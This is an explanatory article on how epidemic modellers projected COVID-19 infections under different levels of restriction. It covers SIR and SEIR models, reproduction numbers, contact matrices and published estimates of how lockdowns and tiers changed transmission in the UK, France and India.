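# Projecting COVID-19 infections under strict, partial and no additional restrictions: how the transmission rate drives the result

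## What a scenario projection is and how it is calculated

A scenario projection is an estimate of how an epidemic would develop if a stated set of conditions held. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used these projections to compare packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures other than drugs and vaccines that reduce transmission, such as closing schools, keeping people apart and isolating the sick. Modellers ran the same model several times for one country and starting date, each time under different restrictions, and plotted the infections from each run.

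The core calculation takes only a few lines, and the simplest version represents the restrictions by a single number, the transmission rate. Interpreting the results has proved harder. Politicians and journalists repeatedly mistook projections for predictions, so the definitions matter as much as the equations.

### Forecasts, scenario projections and reasonable worst cases

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen that accounts for every uncertainty, including what the government will do. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) describe forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones. Both rest on assumptions, but modellers handle them differently. If nobody knows whether schools will close next month, a forecaster has to judge how likely closure is and weight the two possibilities accordingly. A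 modeller making scenario projections runs the two cases separately and usually assigns no probability to either.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, put the contrast as "what will happen" against "what would happen if", and concede that no bright line separates the two. The hub they assessed has collected projections from several research teams since December 2020. An older American project, the Forecast Hub, covered one to four weeks ahead. The Scenario Modeling Hub's projections ran for 12 to 52 weeks, long enough for behaviour and new variants to become very hard to predict, and its organisers coped by specifying such things in advance. The condition carries over to the error bars. A 95% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with 95% probability, but for a scenario projection,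 as Howerton and colleagues define it, that holds only if reality matches the scenario perfectly. (How to score a projection whose conditions never came about is a problem of its own.)

In Britain most of the modelling that reached ministers came through SPI-M-O, a group of academic epidemic modellers whose work fed into SAGE, the government's scientific advisory committee. In a planning annex from early in the epidemic, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released in 2025, SPI-M-O offered two scenarios, one in which measures failed to control the epidemic and one in which they succeeded. The group wrote that a meaningful forecast was impossible, partly because nobody could yet assess how people's contacts had changed or how that had affected transmission. At a 2023 workshop summarised by Nunes, Thommes and colleagues (2024) in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College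 London gave another reason: people may act on a forecast and so make it wrong. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* gives the best-known case. Imperial College released projections of millions of deaths in the absence of social distancing, the American and British governments then took significant action, and the epidemic departed from the projection. That would count as a miss for a forecast, but it did not test the projection of an epidemic without distancing.

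Modellers use the terms "projection" and "scenario" differently. Baguelin uses "projection" for an extrapolation in which present conditions continue, "scenario" for one in which they change, and "nowcast" for an estimate of the epidemic's current state. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report on the UK's pandemic (2023), adds the medium-term scenario. Because nobody could know the effect of a policy change until it appeared in the data, modellers picked several reproduction numbers, applied each from a given date and ran them all forward. American modellers use "scenario projection" more loosely, for any conditional projection, including one in which nothing changes. This broader definition is more convenient for comparing levels of restrictions.

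A set of scenarios can also become a forecast. Runge and colleagues explain that the scenarios must together cover the main uncertainties, and that they are then combined, each weighted by its probability. None of the 17 rounds of US scenarios that they classified in retrospect had this purpose.

A reasonable worst case is a scenario that officials choose for planning. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible form of a hazard, after analysts have discarded extreme and implausible versions. Documents differ on whether it includes restrictions. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, Hallett (2025) defines it as the worst that could realistically happen with no countermeasures in place. But the scenario the UK government used for planning from the end of July 2020 did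 include restrictions. In that scenario, set out in SPI-M-O's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020), infections double by the end of August and again in early September. Policy measures then hold them level until the end of October. Infections quadruple in November, and new measures cut contacts outside the household to half their normal level until the end of March. Weekly infections rise from about 23,000 at the start of July to a peak of about 733,000 in late January, with 85,000 deaths over the nine months.

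The UK health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* cites a reasonable worst case of 840,000 deaths for an unmitigated respiratory pandemic. This shouldn't be compared with the previous figure, which is also called a reasonable worst case, because the two cover different hazards and assume different policies. Actual outcomes can also exceed a reasonable worst case. SPI-M-O reported that infections and hospital admissions in England were both exceeding its winter planning scenario, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to SPI-M document*.

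Hallett concluded that ministers did not understand the difference between forecasts and scenarios. Draft worst cases from the autumn of 2020 became part of the public justification for England's second lockdown, and when events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for predictions they had not made. The published version of SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2020), dated 21 October, warns that neither its projections nor the worst case should be read as a forecast, but people evidently saw the graphs without this warning.

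### Three levels of rules

Debates about lockdown often centered on three levels of restriction. A strict lockdown closes most places where people from different households meet. A partial lockdown closes some of them or limits their capacity and opening hours. "No additional restrictions" keeps only the existing measures in force.

*Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 25 countries, projects infections for January and February 2021 under three scenarios. Each country returns to the strongest measures it had used so far, moves to half of that maximum on a numerical policy score, or keeps the rules it had on 31 December 2020. If a country's December rules already scored above half its maximum, the "50%" scenario relaxes them and so does not fall between the other two.

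Other modellers have graded restrictions by their effect. SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) sets contacts outside the household at 25%, 35% and 50% of their pre-lockdown level, and the July worst case used the 50% figure. Canada's public health agency paired a forecast of the current trajectory with short-term scenarios in which NPIs were tightened or relaxed, according to *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*.

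A scenario with "no additional restrictions" is different from an unmitigated epidemic, which is a hypothetical one with no rules and no spontaneous change in behaviour. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) published standardised projections for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and each report opened with an unmitigated case. In their guide for readers, the LSHTM CMMID COVID-19 Working Group's *Modelling projections for COVID-19 epidemic in [Country X]* (2020), they call that case unlikely for most if not all settings and use it as a baseline for comparing interventions.

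A country that adds no rules in its second winter still has the measures it brought in earlier, and many of its people have changed their habits without being told to. Such background measures can reduce transmission considerably. In its July 2020 worst case, SPI-M-O assumed that case isolation, household quarantine and contact tracing cut transmission outside the home by 40%. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis*, from October 2020, assumed no further policy changes in its worst cases and added the extra contact that winter brings, so these scenarios were pessimistic but not unmitigated.

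### What the curves count

Infections include everyone who catches the virus, while reported cases include only those found by testing. Reported cases are usually far fewer, and the share found depends on how many tests a country runs and where. The number of symptomatic cases falls between the two. In SPI-M-O's planning figures of July 2020, 66% of infections produced symptoms and 2.4% led to hospital, so 1,000 infections would mean about 660 people with symptoms and 24 in hospital. The number of reported cases can't be worked out from these figures without knowing the testing system. The LSHTM reports project symptomatic cases, so even a correct projection will be far from a health ministry's case counts. The LSHTM guide has an entry on this gap.

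Daily infections are those that begin on one day, and cumulative infections are the running total since the projection's start. The total never falls, even when new infections do. In the UK's July worst case, weekly infections fall from 733,000 in late January to 580,000 in late March, but the total still grows by more than half a million a week. The equations below depend on a third quantity, the number of people infectious at one moment. Hospitals plan using its equivalent, the number of beds occupied on a given day. The LSHTM reports give new cases and beds needed on the day of the peak, as well as totals after three, six, nine and twelve months.

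### The SIR model

The simplest model that yields these counts divides a population of N people into three groups: S susceptible people, who can still catch the virus; I infectious people, who can pass it on; and R removed people, who have recovered with immunity or died. The model is a rule for how fast people move from one group to the next.

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{S I}{N}$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{S I}{N} - \gamma I$$

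$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The left-hand side of each equation is the daily change in the size of one group. The transmission rate, β, is the number of new infections that one infectious person would cause per day if everyone else were susceptible. Multiplying β by I gives the daily infections that all infectious people would cause in that case. Multiplying again by S/N, the share of people who can still catch the virus, accounts for contacts with people who are already immune. The result, βSI/N, is the number of new infections per day. Newly infected people leave the susceptible group and enter the infectious group, so the term appears twice with opposite signs. Adding it up over time gives cumulative infections.

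The other term, γI, is the number of people who stop being infectious each day. The rate γ is one divided by the average infectious period. If that period is five days, γ is 0.2, and a fifth of the infectious group stops being infectious each day.

The SIR model simplifies by assuming that everyone mixes at random, immunity never fades, and the transmission rate β stays constant until the modeller changes it. The last assumption is also common in other kinds of model. Hallett notes that models typically represent behaviour as constant except where an intervention alters it, whereas real behaviour changed substantially and often unpredictably.

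In an invented country of 10 million people, one in ten is immune from earlier infection, so about 90% are susceptible. Today 10,000 people are infectious, and the infectious period is five days. Suppose the transmission rate, β, is 0.15 under a strict lockdown, 0.24 under a partial lockdown and 0.36 with no additional restrictions. New infections start at 0.15 × 10,000 × 0.9 = 1,350 a day under the strict lockdown, 2,160 under the partial one and 3,240 with no additional restrictions. In all three scenarios, people initially leave the infectious group at a rate of 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 a day. The number of infectious people therefore falls from the first day under the strict lockdown, but rises by 160 a day at first under the partial one.

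### Reproduction numbers and growth

Epidemiologists usually express the same comparison per case instead of per day. Someone who causes β infections per day for an average of 1/γ days infects β/γ people, if everyone else is susceptible. This ratio is called the basic reproduction number, R0, when no measures are in force and people behave as they did before the epidemic. Under a given set of rules, it is called the controlled reproduction number, Rc. Multiplying Rc by the share of people who are still susceptible gives the effective reproduction number, Rt, which is the average number of people a case currently infects. (None of these is related to R, the removed group.) In the example country, Rc is 0.75 under the strict lockdown, 1.2 under the partial lockdown and 1.8 with no additional restrictions, and Rt starts at 0.675, 1.08 and 1.62 respectively.

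Taking I out as a common factor in the second equation shows why the value 1 matters:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta \frac{S}{N} - \gamma\right) I = \gamma\,(R_t - 1)\, I$$

Both γ and I are positive, so the infectious group grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. While the susceptible share hardly changes, the daily growth rate r = γ(Rt − 1) is constant and the infectious group follows an exponential curve, I(t) = I(0)e^(rt), with a doubling time of 0.693/r. In the example, infections halve every 10.7 days under the strict lockdown (r = −0.065), double every 43 days under the partial lockdown (r = 0.016) and double every 5.6 days with no additional restrictions (r = 0.124).

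When Rt is exactly 1, infections stay at whatever level they have reached. SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) has three scenarios in which R stays at about 1, starting on 18 May, 1 June or 1 July. Each scenario produced a flat line at a different level.

Confusing "no additional restrictions" with an unmitigated epidemic would overstate how fast infections grow. Runge and colleagues use R0 values of 2.2 and 3.0 to illustrate a range of uncertainty. If R0 were 3.0 in the example country, the same arithmetic would give an unmitigated β of 0.6 and a starting Rt of 2.7, and infections would double about every two days, compared with every 5.6 days when the existing measures stay in place.

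### Models with more moving parts

People who catch the virus do not become infectious at once. The SEIR model adds a fourth group, E, for those who are exposed: already infected, not yet infectious. The equation for S stays as it was, and two others take the place of the old one for I:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta \frac{S I}{N} - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I$$

Here σ is one divided by the average length of the latent stage. The extra stage leaves the threshold at Rt = 1 but slows both growth and decline, because each infected person takes longer to infect others. The growth rate r now satisfies (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ) = Rt. If the example country has a latent stage of three days and the same β, the doubling time with no additional restrictions rises from 5.6 days to about 10.

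An age-structured model splits each group by age and replaces random mixing with a contact matrix, a table of how many contacts people of each age have with people of every other age. New infections per day in age group i become

$$p\, S_i \sum_j c_{ij} \frac{I_j}{N_j}$$

where c_ij is the number of daily contacts that a person in group i has with people in group j, and p is the chance that a contact between a susceptible and an infectious person passes on the virus. This lets a modeller represent a school closure by deleting the school contacts, which is how the LSHTM team did it, and it matters a great deal for deaths, because the risk of severe disease climbs steeply with age. The matrices themselves can be shaky. Only four or five contact surveys existed for the whole of Africa when the LSHTM team wrote its guide, so the team used matrices that other researchers had adapted from European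 data.

An individual-based model represents each person separately, with an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and draws at random who infects whom. It suits rules that apply to particular people, such as quarantine for the household of a confirmed case, and it captures the role of chance in small outbreaks. However, it takes more computing time and needs many inputs that somebody has to measure or guess. According to *Chapter 5*, data needs grow exponentially with each added dimension, and the scope for coding errors grows too. The SIR model already contains the mechanism that matters most for how a general tightening or loosening of restrictions changes national infections over a month.

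### Fitting a model before running it forward

A projection starts from the number of people infectious today, which nobody counts directly, so modellers estimate it from what health systems record. They take some quantities, such as the infectious period, from earlier studies. They then try out values for the transmission rate β and for the number of people infectious at some past date, and run the model through the weeks for which data exist. To compare the results with the data, they convert the model's infections into something observable. For example, they calculate hospital admissions from the share of infections that lead to hospital and the usual delay. They then adjust the values to improve the fit. Many combinations fit tolerably well, and a careful team runs all of them forward, which gives a range instead of a single line. The modeller changes β to each scenario's value only from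 the present day onwards.

If reported cases in the example country have been doubling every 5.6 days under the existing rules, with testing unchanged, the growth rate is 0.693/5.6, or 0.124 a day. Adding back the removal rate of 0.2 and dividing by the susceptible share of 0.9 gives a β of 0.36, the value for no additional restrictions. The values for strict and partial restrictions, 0.15 and 0.24, cannot be estimated from the same data because the country is not living under those rules. Modellers have to take them from another source, such as an earlier lockdown.

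The estimated Rt also depends on the choice of model. An SEIR model with a three-day latent stage, fitted to the same growth of 0.124 a day, gives an Rt of about 2.2, compared with 1.62 from the SIR model. Two teams can therefore fit the data equally well but report quite different reproduction numbers.

Reported cases alone are a poor guide to the level of infection. The same case count might correspond to 10,000 infectious people if testing finds one infection in five, or 20,000 if it finds one in ten. The growth rate is the same either way, so the recent curve cannot show which starting number is right, yet doubling that number doubles every infection count in the early weeks of the projection. Surveys that test a random sample of people help to estimate it. Delay is harder to correct for. *Chapter 5* notes that UK estimates of R reflected transmission two to three weeks earlier, and an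 epidemic that doubles every 5.6 days grows roughly six- to thirteenfold in that time.

Some projections, such as the LSHTM country reports, use no surveillance data from the country concerned. The reports started every country with 50 infections on day zero and used a range of R0 values. The team ran its model many times with randomly drawn values and published the middle half of the results and a 95% interval, but warned that such ranges cover only the known sources of uncertainty. It described the reports as teaching tools. That seems fair, because the percentage by which an intervention reduces cases depends only weakly on the assumed transmissibility, according to the team, but the peak could come anywhere from three months to seven or eight.

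### Thirty days in the example country

With the starting point fixed, the projection itself is quick. If the susceptible share stays at its initial value s = 0.9, new infections on day t are βsI(0)e^(rt), and adding them up from the start gives

$$C(t) = \frac{\beta s\, I(0)}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)$$

For no additional restrictions this is 3,240/0.124 × (e^3.72 − 1), or about 1.05 million after 30 days.

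| Rules | β | Rc | Initial Rt | Infections | Daily infections on day 30 | Cumulative infections over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.675 | halve in 10.7 days | 190 | 17,800 |
| Partial lockdown | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.08 | double in 43 days | 3,500 | 83,000 |
| No additional restrictions | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.62 | double in 5.6 days | 134,000 | 1.05 million |

Going from the partial lockdown to no additional restrictions raises β by half and multiplies cumulative infections by nearly 13. The daily figures differ more, by a factor of about 38, because the cumulative count includes the early days, when the two curves were still close. If testing found one in five infections, the country would eventually report about 210,000 of its 1.05 million infections.

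The figure of 1.05 million is too high because the formula keeps the susceptible share of the population at 90% throughout. That many infections would affect nearly 12% of the 9 million people who could still catch the virus. The susceptible share would fall below 80% and Rt would fall from 1.62 to about 1.43, so the later days of the month would bring fewer infections than the exponential curve predicts. Under the strict and partial lockdowns, keeping the share constant causes almost no error, since fewer than 1% of susceptible people catch the virus in the 30 days. The error is larger for faster epidemics. For the unmitigated epidemic, with an R0 of 3.0, the same formula gives 269 million infectious people on day 30 in a country of 10 million.

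## Turning rules into a transmission rate

A lockdown order lists what people may not do, but a model needs a value for the transmission rate, β. Modellers can estimate β from recent case counts only for the rules already in force. For other rules, they have assumed how many contacts the rules remove, used an estimate from an earlier period under similar rules, or fitted β to case counts before and after a lockdown and then adjusted it.

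### Assuming how many contacts remain

Researchers fill in a contact matrix by asking a sample of people to list everyone they met on one day, with each person's age and where they met. Modellers at LSHTM took their data on normal contact patterns in Britain from POLYMOD, a survey from 2005 and 2006.

The transmission rate depends on who loses contacts as well as on the average number of contacts. Suppose a population has equal numbers of children and adults. Each child meets 12 children and 4 adults a day, and each adult meets 4 children and 6 adults, so the average is 13 contacts. If two children and one adult are infectious, they meet 28 children and 14 adults, which is 14 times as many of each. An outbreak settles into this two-to-one ratio whatever mix of ages it starts with, and the multiplier of 14 is called the dominant eigenvalue of the contact matrix. If each child meets six fewer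 children a day, the average falls to 10 and the eigenvalue falls by 29%, also to 10. If each adult instead meets six fewer adults a day, the average again falls to 10, but the eigenvalue falls by only 6%, to 13.2.

The reproduction number follows the eigenvalue, λ:

$$R_0 = p\,D\,\lambda$$

Again, p is the chance of transmission per contact, and D is the number of days a person is infectious. If a rule changes neither p nor D, the new eigenvalue divided by the old one gives the proportional change in the reproduction number. Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020) used this ratio in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, and also assumed that all ages contribute equally to transmission.

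A modeller can therefore represent a rule by shrinking parts of the matrix. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital*, did this for the British government in February and March 2020. They built separate matrices for home, work, school and other places, multiplied each by the share of contacts they expected to remain, and added the results together. Imperial College's Report 9 took a similar approach.

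| Scenario | Home | Work | School | Other | Infectiousness of people with symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closures | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Physical distancing | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Self-isolation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Shielding of people aged 70 and over | 100% | 25% for them | 100% | 25% for them | 100% |
| All four combined | 100% | 50% (25% from age 70) | 0% | 50% (25% from age 70) | 65% |
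| Intensive measures | 100% | 65% (25% from age 70) | 0% or 100% | 59% (16% from age 70) | 65% |
| Lockdown | 100% | 10% | 0% or 10% | 10% | 65% |

Some of these figures are round guesses, while others are calculated from several smaller guesses. For the 65% for work contacts under the intensive measures, the team assumed that 30% of workers could work from home. That leaves 70% of work contacts for the 90% of under-70s classed as low-risk. The team assumed that the other 10% would shield and keep 25% of their work contacts, which makes the weighted average about 65%. The 65% in the last column was calculated differently. About 70% of contacts happen outside the home, and the team assumed that people who isolate would halve those.

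The model covered 66.4 million people in 186 counties. The team ran it 200 times for each scenario, drawing R0 each time from a normal distribution with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. When the four basic measures or their combination were in place for 12 weeks around the expected peak, they cut total cases by 20–30% and delayed the peak by three to eight weeks. None of the four alone could produce a sustained decline. All four together stopped the epidemic in 23 of the 200 runs, but only while they lasted. Only the lockdown periods brought the reproduction number near or below 1.

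A rough calculation shows why even a lockdown this severe only brings the transmission rate down to about 1. If 30% of contacts happen at home and all of those continue, along with a tenth of the other 70%, then 37% of contacts remain. Multiplying 2.7 by 0.37 gives 1.0, so any further reduction has to come from isolating people with symptoms.

The team also simulated long-term intensive measures, with a lockdown whenever COVID-19 patients needed more than a set number of intensive care beds. Without lockdowns, the median projection to the end of 2021 was 11 million symptomatic cases and 120,000 deaths. A trigger of 1,000 beds reduced this to 4.1 million cases and 50,000 deaths, with the country in lockdown 69% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 120,000 cases for this scenario, but that is the peak-week figure.) A trigger of 5,000 beds cut the time in lockdown to 33%, but deaths remained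 at about 120,000.

The same method can reproduce the example country's values of β if everyone mixes at random. Suppose that people there normally have ten contacts a day, three at home and seven elsewhere. The unmitigated β was 0.6, so each daily contact contributes 0.06. Suppose also that masks and isolation of the sick, which stay in force in all three scenarios, cut this by a third to 0.04. A β of 0.15 then corresponds to 3.75 contacts a day, 0.24 to 6 and 0.36 to 9. If home contacts stay at three, 11% of outside contacts remain under the strict lockdown, 43% under the partial lockdown and 86% with no additional restrictions. Infections fall only if less than about 37% of outside contacts remain. If a modeller assumes 11% but the population actually keeps 40%, the model will project a decline when infections are growing.

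The method's main weakness is that nobody had data for the entries in early 2020. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence for their assumptions about contacts. The first check came within weeks, from the first round of a survey called CoMix. Jarvis and colleagues surveyed 1,356 British adults from 24 to 27 March, just after the lockdown began. Participants reported 2.8 contacts a day, 74% fewer than the 10.8 in POLYMOD. Applying the change in the matrix to an R0 of 2.6 gave a reproduction number of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.89).

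So the assumed lockdown was, if anything, too weak. About 58% of the contacts in CoMix took place at home, compared with 34% in POLYMOD. That works out at roughly 1.6 home contacts a day instead of 3.6, and 1.2 contacts elsewhere instead of 7.2. The modellers had assumed that people would keep all of their home contacts and 10% of their outside contacts. People actually kept about 17% of their outside contacts but lost more than half of their home contacts, presumably because they had stopped receiving visitors. The two errors partly offset each other, but they would not have done so under a rule that closed workplaces and still allowed visits.

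Surveys have weaknesses too. CoMix recruited its participants online and relied on their memory of whom they had met. Its first round included no children, so the team filled in children's contacts from POLYMOD. Counting contacts also gives a short chat in a shop the same weight as an evening together at home. When Jarvis and colleagues counted only skin-to-skin contacts, their estimate fell from 0.62 to 0.37. Still, the finding of a very large drop in contacts seems solid. *Evolving social contact patterns during the COVID-19 crisis in Luxembourg* reports a fall of 82% there and cites falls of 86% in Wuhan and 88% in Shanghai.

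### Borrowing an estimate from earlier rules

By the autumn of 2020 people had already lived under several sets of rules, so modellers could use that experience to estimate the transmission rate. Later British teams used the steps of the 2021 reopening plan as a ready-made scale of restrictions.

England introduced three tiers of local restrictions on 14 October 2020. Tier 1 closed pubs and restaurants at 10 p.m. and limited gatherings to six people. Tier 2 also limited mixing between households, and tier 3 closed pubs and some other venues. Infections kept rising, and the government announced a four-week national lockdown from 5 November that kept schools open. While ministers were still deciding, Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021) projected the lockdown's effect in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*.

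Hospital admissions and deaths change only weeks after a new rule takes effect, so the team used data on behaviour instead. Google published data on how much time phone users spent in different kinds of places, and the CoMix survey recorded how many people its participants met. By relating the two, the team could estimate within days how a change in movement affected contacts and transmission. They fitted their age-structured model to English data up to 13 October, including hospital admissions, occupied beds, deaths, antibody surveys and random swab tests. To model the lockdown in England, they applied the fall in movement seen in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had each begun a short lockdown in October.

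Tier 2 reduced Rt by an estimated 2% and tier 3 by an estimated 10%, relative to the level just before the measure began. The projections below run from 1 October 2020 to 31 March 2021. In the lockdown scenarios, the tiers return after four weeks.

| Rules in England | Reduction in Rt during lockdown | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tiers nor lockdown | – | 280,000 | 58,500 |
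| Tiers only | – | 238,000 | 48,600 |
| Northern Irish lockdown, schools open | 22% | 206,000 | 41,500 |
| Northern Irish lockdown, schools closed | 35% | 177,000 | 34,900 |
| Welsh lockdown, schools open | 32% | 186,000 | 36,800 |
| Welsh lockdown, schools closed | 44% | 157,000 | 30,300 |

In the top row, people still had far fewer contacts than before the pandemic, so it does not represent an unmitigated epidemic. The tiers barely changed Rt but still reduced projected deaths by 17%. When Rt is not far above 1, the effect of a small cut accumulates over months.

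A borrowed estimate can be wrong because people may respond differently to the same rule. The English lockdown had similar rules to the Welsh one with schools open, so the team expected it to reduce Rt by 32%. When they analysed the November data, they found a reduction of 22% (95% credible interval 15–29%) and concluded that deaths and admissions would be higher than they had projected. In the example country, with a starting Rt of 1.62, infections would double every 34 days after a 32% cut and every 13 days after a 22% cut. The team's 95% interval for deaths under the Welsh-style lockdown, 34,900 to 38,800, barely reflected the possibility of such an error. They called it a "projection interval" because it left out unforeseen changes in contacts.

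Both lockdowns used for these estimates coincided with the half-term holiday, so nobody could observe their effect with schools open. The difference between the rows for open and closed schools is therefore a model estimate, based on the share of contacts made at school and on what happened when English schools reopened in September.

Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021) studied the same tiers in *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* and found larger effects. They first estimated Rt week by week in 310 local authorities, using cases, deaths and antibody surveys but no information about rules. They then compared areas under different rules, after allowing for a national trend whose strength could vary by area. Because the tiers lasted only three weeks before the lockdown, they also assigned each area a tier for the period back to 1 July, based on its restrictions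 at the time. They estimated that tier 2 reduced transmission by 6% and tier 3 by 23%. Tier 1 added nothing to the trend, which is unsurprising because the limit of six people had already applied nationwide since mid-September.

The gap between 10% and 23% matters because Laydon and colleagues put the average Rt just before the tiers at 1.3. A 10% cut would lower that to 1.17, and the epidemic would keep growing, while a 23% cut would bring it to 1.0. The lower figure may be too low, since phone data miss any change that doesn't alter where people go, such as meeting a friend outdoors. But people in a badly hit town may also have become more careful on their own, and comparing infection rates could mean counting some of that as an effect of tier 3. The model also assumed that no tier could increase transmission. Laydon and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, and neither figure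 can safely be read as the effect of the law alone.

### Fitting the change and then adjusting it

A modeller can also estimate β directly from the observed curve, without modelling behaviour. In *European and US lockdowns and second waves during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Glass (2020) fitted an SEIR model to daily confirmed cases in six countries, using one transmission rate before lockdown and another after it. He fixed the average latent period at 3.8 days and the infectious period at 3.4 days, then searched for the initial number of infections, the two reproduction numbers and the date of the switch that best matched the data. He had to estimate the date because a lockdown affects confirmed cases only after a delay, which varies with how a country tests.

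To project a relaxation, Glass moved the reproduction number part of the way back:

$$R_{\text{relaxed}} = (1-x)\,R_{\text{after}} + x\,R_{\text{before}}$$

With x at 0.25, the country has given up a quarter of the reduction it achieved. Glass calls all of these basic reproduction numbers, but here they are values of Rc. If immunity is ignored, cases would stop falling at the relaxation that makes Rc equal to 1. The table compares this threshold with the relaxation Glass later estimated from the summer's cases, using data up to 22 June for the US and 22 August for the others.

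| Country | R before lockdown | R after lockdown | Relaxation at which decline stops | Relaxation estimated in summer 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 0.73 | 21% | 57% |
| Germany | 2.09 | 0.70 | 22% | 35% |
| Italy | 2.16 | 0.84 | 12% | 49% |
| Spain | 2.42 | 0.71 | 17% | 47% |
| UK | 2.03 | 0.94 | 6% | 31% |
| US | 2.22 | 0.98 | 2% | 29% |

In the May 2020 preprint *European lockdowns and the consequences of relaxation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Glass (2020) advised the five European countries to relax their lockdowns by no more than about 10–15%. All five went well beyond that, and cases rose again in each. But a minister would not have known how to follow the advice, because the model treats society as a single group and does not show whether 15% means opening schools, pubs or neither. Glass acknowledges this and suggests using contact matrices, which brings back the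 assumptions that fitting was supposed to avoid.

Errors in the data also affect the fitted values. Britain expanded testing in April 2020, so confirmed cases fell more slowly than infections did. In the preprint, Glass estimated a post-lockdown reproduction number of 1.02 from British case counts and 0.91 from hospital patients. Only the second estimate is below 1, the level at which an epidemic starts to shrink.

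Estimates of the reproduction number in France vary widely with the choice of model. *Estimating the state of the COVID-19 epidemic in France using a model with memory* gives 3.4 to 6.3 before lockdown, depending on the assumed share of infections that are reported, but only 0.66 to 0.79 during it. In *Modeling the impact of national and regional lockdowns on the 2020 spring wave*, the median across French regions falls from 2.60 before lockdown to 0.71 during it. *Impact of Lockdown on the Epidemic Dynamics of COVID-19 in France* (Roques, Klein and colleagues, 2020) is the outlier, with 0.47 during lockdown.

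Apart from that outlier, the estimates agree much better on transmission during the lockdown than before it. This follows from the SEIR growth formula. When the growth rate is close to zero, R is close to 1 whatever the latent and infectious periods are, but when infections are growing fast, R depends heavily on those periods. The percentage reduction depends on R both before and during the lockdown, so estimates of it also differ. It is 64% by Glass's figures and up to 90% by the most extreme of the others. For a country that plans to repeat a lockdown, the reproduction number it reached last time is usually a safer guide than the percentage reduction.

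A "lockdown rate" can also be fitted to reported cases. Sardar, Nadim and colleagues (2020) did this for India and five of its states in *Assessment of Lockdown Effect in Some States and Overall India*. Their model has an extra group for people under lockdown. Susceptible people enter this group at a daily rate l, cannot catch the virus while in it, and return after 54 days on average. They estimated l from data up to 3 May, then projected cases for 17–31 May with l as fitted, with l cut by 15%, 20% and 30%, and with no lockdown.

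For India as a whole, the results hardly differ. The fitted rate gives 117,645 reported cases over the two weeks, and the three cuts give 119,204, 119,740 and 120,831. Without a lockdown, the figure is 128,379. In Tamil Nadu, a southern state, a 30% cut raises cases from 19,344 to 23,076, and ending the lockdown raises them to 60,390.

The projected differences between levels of restriction in India are small for two reasons, neither of which is evidence that loosening the lockdown would cause few extra infections. First, the team averaged their epidemic model with a statistical forecast that extrapolated past cases and took no account of the lockdown. For India, this forecast had 69% of the weight. Second, the epidemic model calculates new infections per infectious person as β multiplied by S/(N − L − C), where L is the number of people under lockdown and C the number in hospital. Moving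 people into lockdown lowers the top and bottom of this fraction together, so it stays close to 1 while few people have been infected. An infectious person still meets as many people as before, but from a smaller group. Unlike in Glass's model, the lockdown does not reduce β, and it has a large effect only once infection starts to reduce the number of susceptible people still circulating.

Sardar and colleagues estimate that susceptible people in India enter lockdown at a rate of about 0.10 per day. They interpret this as roughly 11% of susceptible people keeping their distance, but because the rate is daily, people accumulate in lockdown. If they enter at 0.104 a day and leave at 1/54 a day, the share under lockdown climbs within weeks to 0.104/(0.104 + 0.0185), or about 85%. Cutting the entry rate by 30% lowers that share only to 80%, so a "30% reduction" in this model is a much smaller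 change than a 30% relaxation in Glass's.

### What the rule itself achieved

Whichever method they use, modellers observe what people did while a rule was in force, and some people do less than a rule requires while others do more. In the first CoMix survey, participants reported that 508 members of their households had been asked to quarantine under health advice, but that 778 had done so. Of the 271 participants who had planned to visit a restaurant in the previous week, 118 found it closed or had the visit cancelled, and another 100 decided not to go. A model that attributes the whole fall in restaurant visits to the closure order therefore overestimates the order's effect.

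The average level of compliance seems to matter more than how much it varies between areas. In their 2020 study, Davies and colleagues let adherence to the combined measures vary at random between counties, and the median projection stayed at 14 million cases and 200,000 deaths. During the English lockdown of November 2020, average compliance was lower than expected.

Governments also tend to introduce rules together. Within about a week in March 2020, the British government advised people to work from home and avoid social contact, closed schools, pubs and restaurants, and ordered everyone to stay at home. Glass does not claim to separate the effects of the lockdowns from those of the restrictions that preceded them, and notes that an earlier study of European countries could not separate them either. This may not matter much for a strict lockdown, since a government that brings back all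 the rules can use the estimate of their combined effect. The effect of a partial lockdown is harder to estimate because it depends on which rules remain, and the data provide little information about individual rules. Even with 310 local authorities to compare, Laydon and colleagues could not estimate the effects of the individual rules within a tier.

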